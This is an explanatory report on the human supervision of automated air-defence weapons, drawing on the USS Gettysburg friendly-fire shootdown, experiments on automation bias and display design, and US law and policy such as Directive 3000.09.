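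The cruiser's crew had spent little time with the force it was defending. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The Gettysburg also did not take part in planning that night's air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships. Members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

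Two systems could have made up for this. The ship's Link 16 data link should have shown the jets' positions, and IFF should have marked them as friendly. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The IFF display had shown old data and failed to match replies with tracks from the ships' shared sensor network. But word of these failures had not reached everyone who needed to know, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators blamed the incident partly on an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked.

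Whether an IFF system is working can change the decision to fire. Suppose that a working system fails to show a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft, a faulty one fails to show it from 50%, and a missile never replies. With the working system, the absence of a reply multiplies the odds of a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 50, while with the faulty one it only doubles them. If the odds were 1 to 20 before the crew checked the IFF display, a crew that wrongly believed the system was working would put the chance of a missile at 71%, when it was actually 9%. Under the 20% firing threshold used earlier, the crew would fire when it should hold fire because nobody had told it about the fault, even though its reasoning was otherwise sound.

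Published accounts disagree about whether equipment was to blame. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor training opportunities, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention equipment. However, the investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, includes the ship's "deficient" IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The equipment contributed, even if it did not force anyone to fire.

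### The night of the shootdown

The Houthis responded to the air strikes sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

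As the jets came back to land, the watch team on the cruiser Gettysburg was changing shifts. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had reduced the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the engagements. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems. Observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The returning Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the watch team mistook them for cruise missiles.

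This was a hard moment to re-establish what was in the air. The incoming sailors had not seen the earlier part of the night, and the departing ones had relied on a data link that was down for about three hours. An unknown object flying towards the carrier would have alarmed anyone who believed that all the jets had landed.

At 11.25 p.m. by the clock the investigators used, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was not the captain of the Gettysburg, gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement.

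A faster order to cease fire could not have saved the first jet, but it might have spared the second crew a near miss, because the ship launched its second missile after the first had exploded. Only about a minute separated the two attacks, though. The delay after the second launch still mattered because the Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly jet, though it did not fire at it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Orders to stop also have to reach the people firing, and The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

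### Over-trust and command error

None of these accounts describes Aegis firing by itself or recommending the shots. The investigators treated the engagement as the captain's decision and judged it "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Most outlets quote them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent".

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's information. The crew apparently treated the lack of a friendly reply as though a working system had looked for one. A sailor who knew about the fault and still took the lack of a reply as proof that an aircraft was not friendly would have shown automation bias. If the sailor had not been told, the inference was a reasonable one from false information,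 and the failure lay with whoever should have passed on the fault report.

The investigators found a command error separate from any misplaced trust in the equipment. Their findings suggest that the shots would not have been justified even if IFF and Link 16 had worked as the crew believed. Sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. The captain knew that strike jets were flying as defenders, because he had called his superiors about it. The investigators also thought he could have understood and allowed for both the faulty equipment and his team's lack of proficiency.

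But the captain had to rely on what his team told him, and they did not tell him enough. The investigators also wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that the team was unable to help him regain it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025 but has not published what other action it took. The redactions make it impossible to say how much each failure contributed.

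Compared with the Patriot shootdowns, the Gettysburg had the kind of human control that critics of automation usually ask for. A senior officer decided to fire, with a full watch team on duty and other commanders on the radio. They could have filled in what the machine left blank, but they shared a false belief about it, and those who had reason to doubt the shot did not stop it.

### What makes a veto real

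A supervisor first needs to know what the system will do next. The tactical director in 2003 had the authority to keep every launcher on standby but gave it up without realising, because the order to prepare was in effect an order to fire. A supervisor needs to know the settings at every console that affects the weapon's behaviour.

The supervisor also has to know which sensors are working. If the watch team on the Gettysburg had been told about the IFF fault, they would have known not to treat the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile. An engineer's record of such a fault is not enough, because the report has to reach whoever may need to stop the shot, including someone who came on watch five minutes ago.

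To catch the machine's error, the supervisor needs evidence from a different source, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a report from another ship. The Gettysburg's crew did not understand the flight plan well, and the clearest radio message came from people the ship was already shooting at.

The operator has to do all this within the decision window. Suppose an operator has 60 seconds, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, and needs 5 to notice the alert, 30 to work out what is happening, 20 to check one other source and 5 to stop the shot. That uses the whole minute. An operator who had already been following the aircraft might need only 5 seconds to understand the situation, which would free 25 seconds for a second check.

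People around the supervisor must also be able to stop a shot, and the crew must hear them. The Navy calls this "forceful backup", and it has to be forceful because a quiet doubt in a noisy room may change nothing. A junior sailor needs permission to interrupt a captain, and a cease-fire call needs a clear route to the console that controls the weapon. Some organisations do manage dangerous work reliably. Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where people stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. The Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier, but the habits on the carrier's flight deck did not protect its returning jets.

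In a mass missile attack, perhaps no supervisor could meet these conditions. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley supports a high degree of automation in such an attack. The main safeguard in that case is the limits commanders set beforehand.

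## Training, displays and hand-over rules that improve reliance

Outside a mass missile attack, a supervisor may have time to catch a machine's mistake. Armed forces can make supervisors more likely to catch mistakes by changing how they train crews, what the screens show, how the watch team works and what the software does when its evidence is weak. Training takes hours or months and has to happen before the engagement. Displays and procedures have to work in the time available to decide, and some that help with a slow aircraft would use up all of that time against a missile.

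### Practising with failures

Operators learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment that trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automatic aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter then told those students how well they had detected faults.

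The students then worked for 100 minutes. After catching nine faults, the aid missed one. Of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail, 80% missed the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups missed it at similar rates (22% and 18%), probably because the first group had learned from the earlier failure. Air-defence crews need to learn this in a simulator, because the first alarm their aid fails to raise in service may be for a missile.

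The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. At the end of the session the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had checked them all and followed the aid anyway. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, by contrast, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely when no alarm had sounded. Instructors therefore need to simulate both false diagnoses and failures that trigger no alarm.

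Each group had about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The students also took the test in the same session as the training, so the results cannot show how often a crew would need a refresher. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The 74% who followed the false diagnosis are consistent with this, but the large drop in missed faults shows that the right practice can still reduce some errors.

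If instructors make the system fail in every exercise, crews may come to doubt it on routine tracks, where it usually performs better than they do. One remedy is to tell crews how much more often failures occur in the simulator than in service.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Crews also need to know which of their decisions went wrong, and they may not be able to tell from the final result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people playing a naval battle game. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many of five aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide, and each choice affected later options. Players changed their approach more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often changed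 the wrong decisions or blamed the wrong adviser.

A crew that is told only that it shot down a friendly aircraft in an exercise could repeat the mistake, for instance because it blames the radar when the label was wrong. Instructors can replay the recording and show each operator's reports beside the sensor data, as investigators did after the Vincennes disaster. This takes hours, so instructors should do it after an exercise or a watch.

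There is less evidence on rehearsing as a team. *The influence of agent reliability on trust* (2008) studied 60 teams of one person and two software agents as they responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Teams with experienced operators accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations. But each team had only one person, so the experiment could not show whether a junior sailor would challenge a captain. The Gettysburg shootdown suggests that a full crew should rehearse a change of watch during an attack, a failed data link and a call to cease fire.

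In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, two serving American officers and a researcher argue that armed forces should monitor operators as well as machines (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023). They compare this with military flying, where crews check the aircraft before and during each flight and evaluators regularly assess the crews. They also recommend introducing AI gradually, starting in training. The article is an opinion piece, and they did not test these measures.

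### What the screen should show

A screen can show how confident the system is at the moment instead of an average reliability figure. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether this helps. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an aid to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

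This is encouraging for air defence, because professionals used the information while flying. However, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, cite an experiment in which showing people an AI's confidence in each case improved their trust calibration but not their performance.

How well operators perform also depends on whether the screen describes the situation or tells them what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared these two kinds of display with no aid, using three groups of nine pilots in simulated icing. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the information was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate, and the loss was particularly large when the display gave commands. On a warship, "climbing through 12,950 feet, civil IFF reply" describes the situation,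 and "engage" is a command. An officer can check the description against other evidence in a few seconds. A command is quicker to follow, so it suits engagements with less time to decide, but only if the system is very reliable at identifying that kind of threat.

The screen should also show which sensors are working. A crew can test its IFF by querying aircraft it already knows are friendly. Suppose, as in the Gettysburg example, that a working system gets no reply from 2% of friendly aircraft and a faulty one gets no reply from 50%. If the crew queries ten known friends, a working system will get no reply from three or more less than once in 1,000 tests, while a faulty one will do so about 95% of the time. The crew can run this test in quiet periods and keep the result on every screen, where it takes a second to read.

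### When more detail or an explanation backfires

Showing people more detail about a system's uncertainty does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

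People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% against 67%). People who saw a score for each step checked less, clicking on links for 32% of questions against 56%. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Participants had no deadline and no medical training, so the percentages may not apply to a crew. Still, a detailed display could make operators feel that the system has already done the checking.

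Explanations carry a similar risk, because software can attach a convincing reason to a wrong label. Suppose it marks an airliner as hostile and adds "heading for the ship, no answer to radio calls". Both facts may be true without showing that the aircraft is attacking. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

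Explanations for a combat crew should therefore be ones an operator can check at a glance, such as the word "descending" beside the last five recorded heights, rather than a paragraph about the software's reasoning. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, likewise consider explanations produced offline a poor fit for time-critical work. Longer explanations are more useful in training and debriefing.

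### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also hide the system's label until the operator has recorded a judgement. Researchers call a step like this, which interrupts automatic acceptance, a cognitive forcing function. *AI Watchdog* reports that such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people made single decisions. But three versions failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The West Point cadets also recorded their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct answers after receiving wrong advice.

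Another version makes people consider why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this significantly reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective measures the most frustrating. A tired sailor who has to complete the same step for every airliner may start pressing any key that clears the screen, so a navy should require the step only for tracks that could lead to a shot.

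Deadlines make people rely more on advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants in a pathology task moved towards an AI's estimate, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The study tests the effect of deadlines more clearly than the aircraft-identification surveys do, but its measure counts all movement towards the AI's estimate, including movement that corrected a mistake.

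Giving people even a brief look before the AI's advice arrives may help a team. In the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, a computer combined the answers of eight people who had received wrong advice. The combined answers were right 74% of the time when the advice had come instantly and 100% of the time when it had come after a delay. The delay may have made people less likely to all make the same mistake, but the slower AI was also more accurate.

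Hiding the label for five seconds suits decisions that take minutes. The delay is a small part of the time available when an aircraft is five minutes away, but almost a third of the 16 seconds available against a fast missile.

### A second source and a duty to speak up

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second person therefore needs different evidence. One operator could work from the combat system while another uses the radio, the flight plan and lookouts' reports, without seeing the system's label. A radio call and reply may take 30 seconds or more, so this method suits a slow aircraft better than a missile.

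Anyone with a reason to doubt a shot should also have a duty to say so. This rule comes from investigations such as the Gettysburg inquiry, and none of the experiments above tested it. But people will sometimes object to a shot that is right. If each of four people independently objects to 5% of real threats, and any objection stops the shot, the crew will hold fire on about 19% of them. A navy can limit this by requiring the person to give a reason, such as "jet returning on that bearing". The officer should check the reason before firing if there is time, but has to weigh it immediately if only seconds remain.

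### Confidence that means what it says

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A navy can check this by grouping past labels by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
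| 60% | 50 | 30 | 29 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 71 |
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 170 |

Chance could easily explain the difference of one in the top row. In the bottom row, chance would seldom move the count by more than about six, so a shortfall of 20 means the system is overconfident. It is wrong 15% of the time when its stated confidence implies 5%. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident, even when their answers are wrong.

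A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. In the earlier example of routine and cluttered tracks, a system that showed "95%" beside every label would pass the calibration test without warning the crew about the cluttered tracks.

### Abstaining and handing over in time

Software can abstain when its confidence is low, leaving the track unlabelled and passing it to a person. Suppose the system in that example abstains on 80% of cluttered tracks and 5% of routine ones, and the operator is right about 80% of the tracks passed on. Errors fall from 50 to about 42 in every 1,000 tracks, but the operator has to judge 125 tracks, which takes 42 minutes at 20 seconds each. If jamming makes half of all tracks cluttered, the system passes on 425 of every 1,000, and judging them takes more than two hours.

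A method called learning to defer trains software to decide which cases to pass to a person, based partly on how accurate that person is. According to Henrique and Santos, the method largely assumes that the person's role does not change. Software trained with rested operators might therefore pass too many tracks to exhausted ones.

The software should also show why it has abstained. On the Gettysburg, a label such as "no identification: data link down" instead of "unknown" would have shown the crew that the missing identification was due to their own equipment.

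A hand-over also has to leave the operator enough time. The operator in the earlier example needed 60 seconds to check an alert and stop the shot. A slow missile leaves a 71-second window, so the system would have to hand over within the first 11 seconds. With a 16-second window, it could not usefully hand over. An operator who was already following the track would need only 35 seconds, so an early warning that a track may need attention can be more useful than a later, more certain one.

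These times are illustrative, and a navy should measure its own in a simulator. It should plan for its slower operators, because about half of any crew will take longer than the typical time. In their study of cars, airliners and missile defences, Kahn and colleagues conclude that a hand-over becomes a weak point without clear communication and enough training. If it is too late for a person to act, the system should follow a rule the commander set beforehand.

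### Authority that shifts during an engagement

Adaptive automation moves tasks or authority between people and machines as workload or conditions change. For example, software might take over routine labelling when an operator has too many tracks, then return it when the workload falls. Inagaki's analysis of an aborted take-off supports the idea in principle, because the better decision-maker changed as the deadline approached.

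Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of such a team. The AI's authority *U* changes at the rate

d*U*/d*t* = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃σ

where *T* is the operator's trust in the AI, *S* is how far the two share the same picture of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The *k*s set how strongly each one counts. Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour of planning for an attack on air defences in a coastal city. For the first half hour, trust and authority rose. Trust then collapsed under the uncertain conditions, and the AI lost its authority abruptly.

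The model's starting values help explain why this happened so late. *U* begins with a rate of change of +0.18, which would stay positive even if the uncertainty doubled. Authority starts to fall only after trust or the shared picture has deteriorated, when the crew is already in trouble. The model involved no human participants, so it cannot show how a real team would behave. But it illustrates a danger of tying authority to trust, because a crew that trusts a bad system will give it more control, then get all of that control back at the worst moment.

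A navy can reduce this danger by forbidding automatic changes of authority during an engagement and announcing any earlier changes on every screen. It can also let the operator choose. A 2026 report by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, studied 17 military aviators in a simulated cockpit task in which they could automate four jobs. It suggests that prompts that respond to workload but leave the choice to the operator may improve reliance.

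The National Academies want people to be able to direct an AI system as well as see what it is doing. For example, an operator might mark a track as a returning jet, and the system would not fire at it for five minutes. The operator is more likely to remember a change they made themselves.

### An algorithm that estimates whose opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos propose software that advises a team on whether to follow the person or the AI in each case. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that receives a description of a case, picks one of several answers and gets feedback on how good that answer was. Over many cases, it learns which answers work best in which circumstances.

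Their version receives the facts of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the team's joint answer. It estimates the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust if it matches. One of the three algorithms they tried, LinUCB, picks the answer with the highest score:

score = predicted reward + bonus for uncertainty

The predicted reward is a weighted sum of the facts and opinions. The algorithm adds a bonus to it that is larger when it has seen few similar cases, so it sometimes picks an unfamiliar answer and learns from the result. A navy could not accept that bonus in a system that advises on firing, because the system might recommend a shot in order to learn from it.

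Henrique and Santos tested the bandit algorithms on records from three earlier experiments. In one, 21 doctors had used an AI's advice to diagnose bowel lesions from videos. Each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. The AI alone scored 6,303 out of a possible 8,619, and the doctors with its advice scored 5,979. The best algorithm scored about 7,858, but another scored about 4,380, less than the doctors scored without advice. A different algorithm did best on each set of records, so these results don't show which one a navy should use.

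The test was also easier than combat, and nobody used the algorithm's advice to make a decision. The 8,619 diagnoses came from only 504 videos, so each lesion appeared about 17 times on average, and the algorithm may have partly learned to recognise lesions it had already seen.

Henrique and Santos state that their method assumes immediate and accurate feedback on every decision. A crew that fires may not learn for weeks what it hit. If it holds fire and the aircraft turns away, the crew may never know whether the pilot had meant to attack. An enemy can also change tactics before the algorithm has learned from the previous ones. The method fits ordinary patrols better, because most aircraft land somewhere and the crew can then confirm what they were, although the algorithm would learn mainly about harmless traffic.

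### A watch-team procedure for three tracks

Suppose four people are on watch aboard the destroyer. A track operator uses the combat system, and a checker has the radio and flight plan but cannot see the system's labels. An equipment supervisor reports faults, and an officer has the authority to decide. Three contacts appear, each on a different day.

In the fast, clear engagement, a missile is flying just above the sea at 900 metres per second, in a sector where the commander has authorised automatic fire. The crew has 16 seconds. In the slow, ambiguous engagement, an aircraft 60 kilometres away is approaching at 200 metres per second and not answering the radio. The crew has 200 seconds if the officer wants to decide before the aircraft is within 20 kilometres.

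In the fast and ambiguous case, a contact appears from behind a headland 15 kilometres away, moving at 400 metres per second. It gives no IFF reply, and friendly jets are returning to the area. Under the earlier assumptions about tracking and interceptors, the crew has 19 seconds.

| Track | Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before the patrol | The crew practises with silent failures and wrong labels | Evidence from small student experiments |
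| All | Every hour | The equipment supervisor tests IFF on known friends and tells everyone the result | Judgement, informed by the Gettysburg inquiry |
| Fast and clear | 0–16 s | The system fires, and the officer stops it only if a friendly aircraft is known to be there | Judgement, based on the time available |
| Slow and ambiguous | 0–15 s | The track operator and the checker each record a judgement before the label appears | Mixed evidence, none from combat crews |
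| Slow and ambiguous | 15–30 s | The screen shows the label, its current confidence and the sensor readings | Evidence from pilots in simulators |
| Slow and ambiguous | 30–150 s | The checker calls the aircraft and consults the flight plan and another ship | Judgement, supported by the arithmetic of independent errors |
| Slow and ambiguous | 150–200 s | The officer asks for doubts, says what would change the decision, then decides | Judgement, informed by investigations |
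| Fast and ambiguous | 0–3 s | The system releases chaff and alerts the officer and checker | Judgement |
| Fast and ambiguous | 3–12 s | The checker answers one question: is a friendly aircraft due on that bearing? | Judgement |
| Fast and ambiguous | 12–19 s | The officer decides, or the commander's preset rule applies if nobody responds | Judgement, supported by the arithmetic of expected harm |

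For the missile, the screen needs only the track, the time left and a stop button. An explanation would distract the officer, who has no time to check it. For the slow aircraft, the crew can prepare weapons while investigating, as the crew of the Coontz did in 1987. If the evidence is still balanced after 200 seconds, the officer can decide to wait, knowing that this leaves less time to defend the ship.

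The third track is the hardest. The checker can answer within nine seconds only if already following the returning jets when the contact appears. A "yes" is a strong reason to hold fire, but a "no" is weaker evidence because the flight plan may be out of date.

The preset rule would be based on the earlier arithmetic, allowing the system to fire during a raid but not when many friendly aircraft are in the air. Before the watch begins, the commander has to tell the whole team which rule applies.

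## Laws and policies on who must decide

A firing rule that a commander sets before a watch must comply with the law of war, which governs what a force may attack and how carefully it must check first. The law applies equally to shots fired by an officer and shots fired by software under a preset rule. Most of it predates today's automated weapons, so governments have added policies on how much of the firing decision may be automated.

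### The law of war in cases of doubt

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. The rule of precautions requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one, and a similar presumption protects buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The United States has never ratified the protocol, though it accepts some of the protocol's rules as customary law that binds every state.

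The protocol leaves much of the law of combat at sea and in the air to other sources. One is the San Remo Manual, an influential but non-binding text that a group of legal experts completed in 1994. Under the manual, a force that doubts whether an airliner is helping the enemy must presume that it is not. This presumption protects an aircraft that the force already knows to be an airliner. It does not address misidentification, which was the error the crew of the Vincennes made.

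The Pentagon's own law-of-war manual comes closer to addressing that problem. Its rule since 2023 is that commanders are to presume a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military target. In 1988 Admiral Crowe took the opposite view, that Captain Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". The newer rule still might not have saved Flight 655, because Rogers had received false reports of a military IFF reply and a descent, both of which indicated a military target. The manual also sets no minimum probability that a target is military before a commander may fire.

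"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with less time is required to check less. But the commander who authorised automatic fire may have had hours to look up the air routes, and the legal standard for that earlier decision is what was possible then.

The rule of distinction protects civilians, so it did not cover the airmen killed by Patriot missiles in 2003. Friendly forces depend mainly on rules of engagement, safety procedures and working identification friend or foe (IFF) systems for protection from their own side's fire. A weapon can therefore comply with the law of war and still be too dangerous to its own side to use.

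### Human judgment and human control

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a person can exercise the required judgement by choosing the weapon's mode or writing the firing rule, without approving each shot.

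Many campaigners and governments prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists it among remedies for the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, alongside design limits and oversight throughout a system's life. The phrase has no agreed definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed one of the more concrete versions in 2021. This proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and the presence of civilians, and require a human supervisor who is able to intervene in time.

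Suppose a destroyer's crew puts its Phalanx gun in automatic mode during a 20-minute missile raid, over open water, with an officer at the console. The gun could satisfy both standards, because the captain has judged that the danger justifies the mode, and the target, time and area are all limited.

The two standards lead to different judgements if the captain leaves the gun in automatic for a 90-day patrol near an air route. The gun's design still allows human judgement, and the captain may have thought hard before choosing the mode, so a critic relying on the American directive would have to argue that the captain broke its separate duty to use the weapon with appropriate care. Under the Red Cross standard, the length of the patrol and the civilian traffic would count against leaving the gun in automatic, however carefully the captain had thought about it.

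The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by what its design lets an operator do, so the gun stays in that category while its operator is away from the console, as the Stark's was for 20 minutes. This holds even if leaving the console breaches the gun's operating procedures. A standard based on control, by contrast, is not met when nobody is there to exercise that control.

Supporters of the American wording can reply that a tank's defence against rockets and a long-range attack drone need different kinds of judgement, and that a single test would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. But this flexibility lets almost any arrangement be called appropriate. A control standard can also be met too easily, because an officer with three seconds to use a veto formally has control but can exercise little of it.

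The American directive allows supervised weapons to fire without anyone approving the shot, but officials have also described it as stricter than that. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### The exemption for urgent defence

Under the 2023 directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against urgent or mass attacks. The conditions for this exemption closely match the four premises of the argument from speed.

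| Premise of the argument from speed | Corresponding rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| A person cannot decide in time | The attack must be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, meaning one with too many weapons to handle singly |
| The system identifies the threat reliably | Realistic testing against enemies who adapt, but no minimum accuracy |
| People have set limits in advance | Local defence against equipment only, within the time and area that the commander intends |
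| Missing the threat would do grave harm | The weapon must protect a place or vehicle with people in it |

The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still has to go through testing and a legal review, and the armed service has to certify that its operators are trained. Before development and again before fielding, officials are also supposed to record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

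Several of the remaining rules address failures described earlier. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A misunderstanding about this had fatal results when Patriot launchers were ordered to "ready". The system must also clearly show its own status, which the Gettysburg's crew needed when the ship's IFF failed. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

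In some respects the directive goes further than the argument from speed justifies. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is not urgent. Since there is also no crew to protect, two of the argument's four premises may not hold. Both exemptions are limited to "materiel", or equipment, but an aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside. The exemptions therefore appear to cover automatic fire at crewed aircraft, which have been misidentified before, with people killed as a result.

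The directive also sets looser rules for changes to exempt weapons. An approved weapon normally needs a new senior review if its algorithms or operating conditions change substantially. But a navy that replaced an exempt gun's fixed rules with a machine-learning classifier would have to test the new software and could skip the senior review, as long as the gun kept the same defensive role.

The exemption doesn't limit how long a crew may leave a weapon in automatic mode. Senior officials review a type of weapon and its intended use, but the danger at any given time depends on the mode, the sector and the traffic, so the rules of engagement and the captain's orders have to cover those conditions.

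The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon and later worked on the West Point experiment, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies on such weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to their ethical and legal risks.

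The directive does not cover decision-support software unless it is part of a weapon system. Under the directive, an officer who approves a long list of targets from Maven has selected them, however briefly they looked at each one. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more scrutiny to systems like the one used before the Minab strike, though it would not have corrected the school's entry in the target database.

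### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days (until 3 September) to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

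The administration's memorandum blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, and a weapon that gave its operator only a veto could meet that definition. It never mentions human judgement over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep or weaken the existing standard without contradicting the memorandum.

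The Pentagon had 90 days to rewrite the directive, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. A revision that met its deadline could therefore have set rules for fielding weapons before the new test methods were ready.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American troops. The United States might then lose its bases in those countries or its right to fly over them, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an attack by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon into firing at the wrong target.

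That last argument goes beyond the usual worry about accidents. Range tests can measure how often a weapon mistakes ordinary aircraft for threats, but an enemy seeking a political crisis needs only one mistake and can choose when and where it happens. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether its new autonomous warfare group had anyone assigned to address civilian harm. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

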